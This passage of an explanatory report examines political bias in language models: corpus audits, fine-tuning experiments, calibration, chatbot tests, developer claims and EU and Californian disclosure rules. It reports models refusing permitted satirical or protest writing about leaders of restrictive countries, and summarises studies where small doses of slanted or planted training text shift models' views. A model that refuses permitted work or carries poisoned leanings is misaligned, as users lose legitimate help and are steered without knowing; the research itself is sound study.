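To get a more reliable count, people with different political views could label a random sample of the corpus, including documents that the models had classed as neutral. The auditor could compare these labels with the models' to measure the models' error rates on each side, then use those rates to estimate the true numbers of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. The corrected figures would still depend on where the human labellers place the political centre, but the auditor could report how the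 left-to-right ratio changes when only Democrats' or only Republicans' labels are used.

### What the correlation with models shows

Ceron and colleagues then asked whether models take the positions found in their training data. They used 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that match voters in seven European countries with parties. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week, and agreement counts as support for a larger welfare state. They reworded each statement in several ways, combined the versions with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They calculated a model's stance on each statement from how often it agreed and disagreed, using the same formula as for documents. Stronger and more consistent stances count for more in the policy score.

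Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's scores and its training dataset's scores averaged 0.88. For Pythia, the correlation was not statistically significant. Pythia and Falcon 2 are base models, which often give contradictory answers to different wordings of the same question, so their positions are harder to measure.

The correlation of 0.88 is high, but it is based on only eight policies. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98.

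The wording of the policies also makes a high correlation easy to obtain. Support for four of them counts as left-leaning and support for the other four as right-leaning. A model that was equally left-leaning on everything might score +0.5 on each of the first four policies and −0.5 on each of the others. These scores would not reflect which policies its training text supports strongly and which it hardly supports at all, yet they would have a correlation of 0.91 with those of RefinedWeb and 0.90 with those of the Pile. The result Ceron and colleagues report could therefore mean only that models and datasets both lean left, whatever the reason.

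Reversing the signs of the four right-leaning policies, so that a positive score always means left-leaning, removes this effect. The correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile is still 0.98 afterwards, so either the two corpora share a detailed pattern or the labeller makes the same errors on both. Repeating the calculation with the models' scores would show whether those scores also follow the pattern.

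Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause. They still consider pretraining the likely main source of the models' lean, because base models already take the same sides as the finished assistants. However, the correlations can't identify which corpus is responsible, because the corpora are so alike that a model's scores would correlate strongly with any of them. Xu and colleagues, for example, found significant correlations with Dolma for six of their eight models, although only the two OLMo models had definitely been trained on it.

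Some of the match between the corpora and the models' answers could also come from the labeller. Llama 3 70B rated the documents for Xu and colleagues and was also one of the eight models tested. If language models read political text in similar ways, using one to rate a corpus may overstate how closely the corpus matches models' answers. The survey responses came from people, so their match would not be inflated in this way. Post-training is another possible cause, since the positions in its data mostly agree with those in the pretraining corpora. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change the political text and train a model on the result.

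## Experiments that train models on slanted text

Researchers usually test whether slanted text makes a model politically biased by training an existing pretrained model further on such text. This takes far less compute than pretraining a new model.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained copies of two small models, GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of six collections of text. Three were collections of news articles (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning), and three were collections of posts from Reddit forums (left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political). The left-leaning posts came to about 35 million tokens. Feng and colleagues used a classifier to remove hateful text so that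 they could study the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

They measured each copy's lean with the Political Compass questionnaire, whose economic and social scores run from −10 (left or liberal) to +10 (right or conservative). The models generally moved in the direction of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news articles changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Training for longer on more text did not push the scores to the ends of the scale.

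Most of the models ended up further from the centre when trained on text from after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 than when trained on earlier text from the same kinds of source.

Feng and colleagues then trained four of the partisan copies of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. Any consistent difference between the detectors therefore comes from the partisan text. The table gives their scores out of 100 on hate speech aimed at different groups.

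| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The copies trained on left-leaning text scored one or two points higher at detecting hate speech aimed at Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report the opposite pattern for hate speech aimed at men and white people, but it is less consistent because the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the lowest score for men.

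The original RoBERTa classified political claims as true or false with an accuracy of 88.8 per cent, averaged over the two classes. This fell to 87.8 per cent after training on left-leaning Reddit posts and 86.0 per cent after training on right-leaning ones. The retrained models tended to be stricter with false claims from media with the opposite leaning. These effects are small, but developers use similar classifiers to clean training text, so a political lean in one dataset could affect which pages enter the next.

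### Reward models trained only on facts

Text that is not slanted can also give a model a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score possible answers during post-training. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic in a similar style. In an example from MIT News' *Study*, one statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the other is that employers should decide. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

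This left lean might have come from the people who supplied the preferences, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to give high scores to true statements (for example, that the British Museum is in London) and low scores to false ones (for example, that the Danube is the longest river in Africa). They used four sets of statements and three sizes of the Pythia language model, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model.

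The size of the gap depended on the topic. The table combines the overall and topic-specific effects from the regression. A negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
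| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

Hidden political cues in the factual datasets might explain this lean. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and removed it before training. Style could still give a cue, for example if false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often. To check, they trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of facts written by language models, but not on the other three.

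Another explanation is that the lean was already in Pythia. Ceron and colleagues count about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its pretraining corpus, the Pile. If left-leaning positions appeared there more often alongside well-established facts, training a model to reward facts could raise the scores of those positions too. In MIT News, the computer scientist Yoon Kim, who was not involved, says that language models mix concepts together internally, so training for one task can bring out an unexpected bias in another.

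Reward models can inherit values from the model they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variations of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. They found a matching difference in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. Their tests concern individual achievement and personal relationships rather than political leaning, so they support inheritance as a mechanism but do not show that it explains the results for Pythia.

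Left-leaning statements may also fit the facts better on some topics. This could explain a gap on climate change, where one side more often disputes the science. But the reward models trained on facts showed only a small gap there and a much larger one on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. Training facts about subjects such as rivers and museums can't settle value questions such as whether employers should have to offer family leave. Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* leaves open whether the supposedly objective datasets or the models' existing associations are responsible.

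Training the reward models to prefer false statements would help show why they lean left. If the lean reversed, the models must connect truth with left-leaning positions, but if it stayed the same, the cause would lie elsewhere. To find out where such a connection came from, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on base models whose pretraining corpora have different political mixes.

### Small amounts of slanted post-training data

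Fine-tuning experiments give the clearest evidence about the effects of small amounts of slanted text. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 political questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on answers about one of six topics and tested them on all six. GPT-4 also labelled the political leaning of the models' answers, and the score was the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones.

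After Llama 2 was trained on only 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, its scores on race and economics fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value. Training on 100 right-leaning answers moved the model clearly to the right on those two topics but hardly at all on immigration. GPT-3.5 shifted even more than Llama 2 when both were trained on 1,000 answers.

Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 slanted answers with 52,000 ordinary ones, so that the slanted answers made up about 2 per cent of the data. The slanted answers still shifted Llama 2 substantially. Training on the ordinary answers alone moved the model somewhat to the left, so the control was not politically neutral.

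GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, so it might have recognised its own partisan phrasing. Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, and also with the Political Compass, and found the same general pattern.

Finer political distinctions are harder to train into a model. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3 learned to represent positions from the progressive left to the conservative right, but that neighbouring positions were sometimes hard to tell apart.

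A dataset with no overt political content can shift a model's politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers. The answers on economics favoured one school of thought but were factually defensible and named no parties or politicians. Graham and colleagues then asked about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had a language model rate each answer's political lean from 0 to 1. Positive shifts in the table are to the left.

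| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice with a diversity focus | 50 | +0.152 |

Training on answers about musical taste had a similar effect. A model trained to prefer country music moved right, and one trained to prefer pop, indie and hip-hop moved left. An auditor who sorted these answers into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral would probably label nearly all of them neutral and so miss the cause of the shift.

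Part of the effect may be a simple association between words. GPT-4.1 originally chose right, clockwise or a similar option in 47 per cent of questions about physical directions. The share was about 54 per cent after training on right-leaning economics and about 41 per cent after training on left-leaning economics.

Graham and colleagues also wrote a "balanced" set of economics answers, and the model trained on it ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. The set may have been balanced relative to the other two, but not relative to whatever had shaped GPT-4.1's existing views.

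The size of the effect varied between models. In Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, the left-leaning economics answers produced a shift of 0.09 and the right-leaning ones 0.04. Mixing the slanted examples with an equal number of ordinary ones also weakened the effect. In GPT-4.1, about half of the leftward shift remained, while the rightward shift was still significant on only two of ten topics.

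### Transfer between languages

If a model's lean in German came only from German text, an auditor could examine each language separately. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested whether a lean carries over between languages, using statements from English-language party manifestos. They trained Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on 20,000 ranked answers. In the left-leaning version of the data, the higher-ranked answer agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. The right-leaning version reversed the ranking.

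The models then answered questions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Their positions shifted in all five languages, usually by similar amounts, although all the training examples were in English. Weeber and colleagues report only one significant difference between languages, in Llama's answers on the welfare state after right-leaning training. The right-leaning data had a larger effect, probably because both models already leaned left.

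A left-leaning answer in Italian is therefore weak evidence about the Italian part of a corpus. Transfer may be less complete between more distant languages. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media, for example, the effect was weaker in English than in Japanese.

### Using experiments to calibrate a test

Experiments like these could eventually help researchers estimate the political lean of a dataset that nobody outside a company can read. They would train several models that differ only in the political mix of their data, give them all the same test, and record how the score changes with the mix.

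Suppose that models trained on left-to-right ratios of 1, 2 and 4 had left-lean scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The relationship would be

score = 0.1 + 0.1 × log₂(ratio).

A model with a secret corpus that scored 0.25 would then appear to have trained on about 2.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The calibration would also correct the test's zero point. In this example, a model trained on equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents scores 0.1, so a score above zero would not by itself show that the training data leaned left. The result would still give only the ratio in the corpus, not whether the developer's selection had caused it or what it ought to be.

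Existing experiments are too few and too unlike real training to provide such a curve. One problem is that a model's score can depend heavily on how the test questions are worded. When Weeber and colleagues checked 15 models for consistent answers to reworded questions, only six passed at least half of the checks. If rewording could move the score in the example by 0.1 either way, the estimated ratio would be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.7. Results also depend on the test's format. Weeber and colleagues' right-leaning training moved the models' agree-or-disagree answers to the right, but nearly all the models still leaned left when they wrote summaries of political issues.

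The Political Compass has a further weakness. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changed models' scores whatever the content of the training text. For Gemma, three quarters of the training tasks caused a significant change, and the share was the same for control and target texts. Feng and colleagues' results are more informative than a single shift would be, because opposite kinds of text generally moved the scores in opposite directions, but the size of each shift may partly reflect the extra training itself.

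The doses are also hard to compare with a real corpus, which contains text that leans both ways. Chen and colleagues used a 2 per cent dose of slanted examples that all leaned the same way. In the Olmo 3 sample, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by a similar amount, 1.7 per cent of all documents, but the corpus also contains thousands of right-leaning documents for every 10,000 left-leaning ones. It is unclear whether a model's lean depends on the ratio between the two sides, the difference between them, or the total amount of political text, so a calibration would have to vary these separately.

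Additional training may not have the same effect as pretraining from scratch. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined saved versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia from different points in training and found that the models acquired social stereotypes mostly early in pretraining. If political associations form in the same way, the same text could have a different effect at the end of training than at the beginning.

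Post-training can change the lean again. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and post-trained versions of three model families and attributes their partisan pattern mainly to post-training, but Ceron and colleagues give pretraining the larger role. In the worked example, if post-training had added 0.1 to the secret model's score, the estimated ratio in its pretraining corpus would fall from 2.8 to 1.4.

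### Pretraining from scratch

No published experiment appears to have pretrained language models from scratch on different mixes of left-leaning and right-leaning text. On subjects other than politics, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that text planted in pretraining data made models favour particular products and factual claims even after post-training.

*Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how AI systems behave, is the closest template for a political experiment. It pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens. In some versions, roughly 1 per cent of the training data consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving either well or badly in difficult situations. The study then gave each model scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action.

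Without added documents, the model chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51 per cent, while adding the same amount about good behaviour lowered it to 9 per cent. The added documents closely matched these scenarios, so the researchers also used scenarios without matching documents. In those, the documents about good behaviour still reduced harmful choices from 40 to 6 per cent, but the documents about bad behaviour made no difference. Equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text might likewise have unequal effects.

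Adding the documents only during the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit. This suggests that additional training can sometimes replace a full run, despite the evidence that models pick up stereotypes early. An experiment on political bias could test both methods on the same text.

Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, so testing five political mixes three times each would take about 300,000. The models would also have to go through post-training, because it can reverse the effect of the added documents. After identical post-training, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour made fewer harmful choices than the one without added documents. If the same can happen with political text, adding left-leaning documents to a pretraining corpus could produce a chatbot that leans less to the left.

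## What can be inferred when the training data are secret

Outsiders can infer what ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other widely used models were trained on only from the models' answers. Memorisation tests can suggest that a model was trained on a particular text, but they do not reveal the political mix of the whole corpus.

### Two recent tests of finished models

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers, according to Stanford's business school. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. In June 2026 *The Washington Post* tested six chatbots with questions that built on theirs, but instead recorded whether each answer gave arguments from one side or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left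 on political questions* reports the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as built on conservative principles. The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions. If so, Claude and Grok differ by one answer, and the figure for GPT-5.5 has a margin of error of about 14 points. The test also counts a two-sided answer as the balanced one, and The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus.

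The second test concerns governments. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its researchers chose five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). They made seven requests in English about each of four leaders or institutions in each place, repeated every request five times, and collected 13,524 answers.

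The models refused 34 per cent of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick when the target was in a restrictive country and 14 per cent when it was not. One Claude model wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand.

Training text from censored countries might explain this, but other results from the same test fit that explanation poorly. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones, which one would not expect from a corpus full of official praise. Taiwan, where criticism is legal, had a higher refusal rate than one of the five restrictive countries. The refusals could come from caution about users' safety, which some models gave as a reason, although the Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own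 behaviour is unreliable. The Board could not determine the cause. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) mentions biases in the training data and companies' assessment of their own risks and liabilities as possible causes.

### Why an answer does not identify the corpus

Several things come between a pretraining corpus and an answer, and any of them can create a lean or hide one.

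Post-training is the largest obstacle to inferring a model's pretraining data from its answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent for Google's Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 per cent for Meta's Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. Post-training does not change the pretraining corpus, so Gemini's two-sided answers in the *Post*'s test are no evidence that Google trained it on a balanced corpus.

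Developers also place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes one for Grok that permits the model to ignore a demand for a partisan answer and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". A company can change these instructions quickly, without retraining the model. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that instructing models to be neutral made their answers look less slanted to readers. In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights that matched Elon Musk's public position, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention. That is plausible, but the answer alone could not show whether any intervention by xAI was in the system prompt, the post-training data or the corpus.

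The Oversight Board reduced this problem by accessing the models through developer interfaces, using its own two-sentence system prompt, and switching off the cloud providers' extra content filters. Post-training remained a possible cause. In an ordinary chatbot, web search is another possible cause, because the answer may reflect a search engine's ranking as much as the model's training.

The test itself can also produce an apparent political lean. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises research in which small changes to question format greatly shifted models' measured positions. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chatbots 11 political questionnaires. Most of the questionnaires placed the chatbots left of centre, but one, the Nolan Test, classified most of them as centrist.

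Sometimes the zero point of a bias scale doesn't represent political balance. Khetan and Khetan had three language models judge how chatbots behaved in political role-plays, on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). As a check, they submitted a deliberately balanced answer, which scored 15.5. Seven of the eight chatbots scored between 25 and 39, so they were left of the balanced answer, but by much less than their scores suggest.

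*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* accepts that many of these tests are poor, especially multiple-choice ones, but argues that the left lean is hard to doubt when so many studies find it. That is a fair argument about the models' answers, but it does not establish whether the corpus leans left, because a balanced corpus followed by left-leaning post-training could produce the same answers as a left-leaning corpus followed by neutral post-training.

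### Whether base models already lean

Testing a base model rules out post-training as a cause of any bias found. Outsiders can do this only when the developer has released the base model, and the results seem to conflict.

Rozado gave the 11 questionnaires to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The models scored close to the centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from answers chosen at random. Taken at face value, this suggests that the chatbots' lean comes from post-training, and several later comparisons agree. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* places three base models near the centre of a scale based on an American election survey, and their post-trained versions close to strong Democrats. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven pairs of models from American, French and Chinese developers on geopolitical questions and attributes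 the bias to post-training, amplified by the language of the prompt.

By contrast, Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already take the same sides as finished assistants, but more weakly. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) also reports a lean in base models. It compares three base models with their post-trained versions by how much more positive their answers were about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump.

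| Type of question | Base models | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Positive aspects of their policies | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Negative aspects of their policies | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The base models already showed about two thirds of the later gap on neutral questions, but a tenth of it on questions about the policies' negative aspects.

Much of the disagreement comes from how badly base models answer questionnaires. In Rozado's tests, 42 per cent of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11 per cent of the chatbots'. Even the apparently valid responses were hard to interpret. Rozado's automatic labelling agreed with human reading 93 per cent of the time for chatbots and 56 per cent for base models. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.91 for chatbots and 0.41 for base models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

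Noise of this kind does not average out to the right answer. Suppose that a share *v* of a model's answers depends on the content of the question and the rest are arbitrary. If arbitrary answers score zero on average, then

measured lean = *v* × true lean.

The chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic scale of the Political Compass, where −10 is furthest left. A base model with the same lean would score about −0.9 if only a quarter of its answers depended on the content of the questions. Post-training that taught it to answer questions, but had no political effect, would then appear to move it almost three points to the left. Rozado raises the possibility that a lean from pretraining becomes visible only after fine-tuning, and calls the results for base models inconclusive.

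Poor labelling alone probably would not hide a lean of that size. If 0.41 is a rough guide to how much of the signal remained, a score of −3.69 would shrink to about −1.5, still left of centre. Either the models' answers were also largely arbitrary, or their lean was smaller than the chatbots'. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) likewise places base models around zero, but with large statistical uncertainty because of the quality of their answers. Forcing a model to choose an option guarantees a valid answer, but the choice may depend on the order of the options rather than their content.

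Larger samples make a small lean easier to detect, but they do not make the lean itself larger. Ceron and colleagues sampled responses to each statement about two thousand times, including negated and reversed wordings so that a general tendency to agree would not be mistaken for a political lean. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 still had no significant stance on two of the eight policies, and Pythia had none on four.

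The most useful evidence comes from Rozado's later paper, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. Rozado let base models write freely, then examined their partisan phrases, policy recommendations and tone towards public figures, and found a mild left lean with all three methods. Base models scored in the centre only on the questionnaires, which suggests that the format of the 2024 test accounts for much of its result.

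Weak instruction-following can therefore explain most of the dispute over whether base models lean at all. How much post-training adds to the lean is still unclear, because incoherent text also makes base models' lean in free writing look smaller. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' positions on Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. Khetan and Khetan report almost the same score for a model they label "Qwen Base" (25.7) as for its instruction-tuned version (26.1), but the first may not strictly be a base model, since it can sustain a long role-play.

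A better test would train a base model to answer questions using only examples from nonpolitical subjects such as arithmetic and cookery, then measure its political lean. If the full lean still appeared, pretraining would be the likely source. The test would need several different sets of examples, because Graham and colleagues found that training on answers about musical taste can shift a model's politics.

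### What developers say

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics because of the kind of training data available on the internet. Musk had given a similar explanation for Grok's answers in December 2023.

Audits of open corpora have found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, which is consistent with Meta's explanation that political bias comes from internet data. But Meta did not publish its corpus or name the reference against which the internet leans left. In the same announcement, it reported that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3. Without the data for both models, nobody outside the company can tell whether Meta changed the corpus, the post-training or both. A developer also has a reason to blame internet data, since this places the fault outside the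 company.

In February 2023, OpenAI described the cause more broadly, explaining that its models learn from internet text and then from human reviewers. It published part of the reviewers' guidelines, which told them not to favour any political group, and called any biases that still emerged "bugs, not features".

A third explanation is that developers train on each other's output. The Decoder suggests this for Grok, and Rozado suggests it for chatbots in general, with ChatGPT as the original source. Rozado adds that it would be surprising if ChatGPT's text had determined the politics of every model tested. If that text did play a large part, similar answers from several companies' models would not be independent evidence about each company's training data.

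### Paired prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI have developed tests that don't require choosing a reference mix. In Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, each request comes in two versions, one from each side. A model might have to argue that rent control helps tenants and, in a separate conversation, that it harms them. A language model then grades whether the two answers are equally thorough, willing and well argued. The test contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

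OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts on each topic range in wording from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader checks the answers for faults such as uneven coverage, refusals and political opinions presented as the model's own. OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal prompts made the answers less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did.

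These tests use symmetry as the standard, so testers don't have to decide what share of the web or the electorate each side deserves, but they still have to decide which requests are mirror images. Essays for and against a higher minimum wage are a reasonable pair. Essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism are not, and treating them alike would make a model less accurate.

A model can also pass a symmetry test and still lean to one side when a question is neutral. By Anthropic's measure, Grok 4 was even-handed in 96 per cent of pairs and GPT-5 in 89 per cent. But a later version of Grok 4 gave only left-leaning arguments in response to 40 per cent of the *Post*'s questions, and a later version of GPT-5 did so for 80 per cent. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but writing a good essay for either side on request is a different task from choosing which arguments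 to give when the question doesn't specify a side.

Neither test measures the training data. A developer could pretrain on a corpus with three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, post-train the model on matched pairs of essays, and get a perfect score.

### What developers must now disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

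The summary must name the main public datasets and describe the other sources, including licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data. For crawled text, it must list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The summary gives the total amount of text only as a broad range, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

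California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size, time period, any cleaning and its purpose, and whether they include copyrighted, personal or synthetic data. It does not have to list domains. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. The American federal order on neutral AI concerns what agencies buy and creates no comparable public record.

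A list of top domains would help with a few of the audits described earlier. Researchers could check whether a company's data include a state broadcaster's site or a newspaper that blocks the company's crawler. They could also use reviewers' ratings to count the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets on the list.

Those counts could mislead badly because the template does not require disclosure of how much text came from each domain. A list of ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning outlets would look the same whether each group supplied a million articles or one supplied a million and the other ten thousand. The top tenth of domains probably holds most of the text, but small partisan sites and propaganda networks may fall below the cut-off. Scripted government news on a commercial portal would be listed under the portal's name.

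The list of domains also can't be used to calculate a retention ratio, because a domain can stay on the list after a filter has removed most of its political articles. Stances and unequal treatment within a topic are visible only in the documents. For post-training data, knowing which model wrote the example answers doesn't show which answers the developer kept.

Auditors could do most of these audits with a random sample of documents from before and after each filter, along with the number of times each document appears in the final mix. Developers worried about copyright or trade secrets could let independent auditors read the sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the counts. Neither the European template nor the Californian law requires this.
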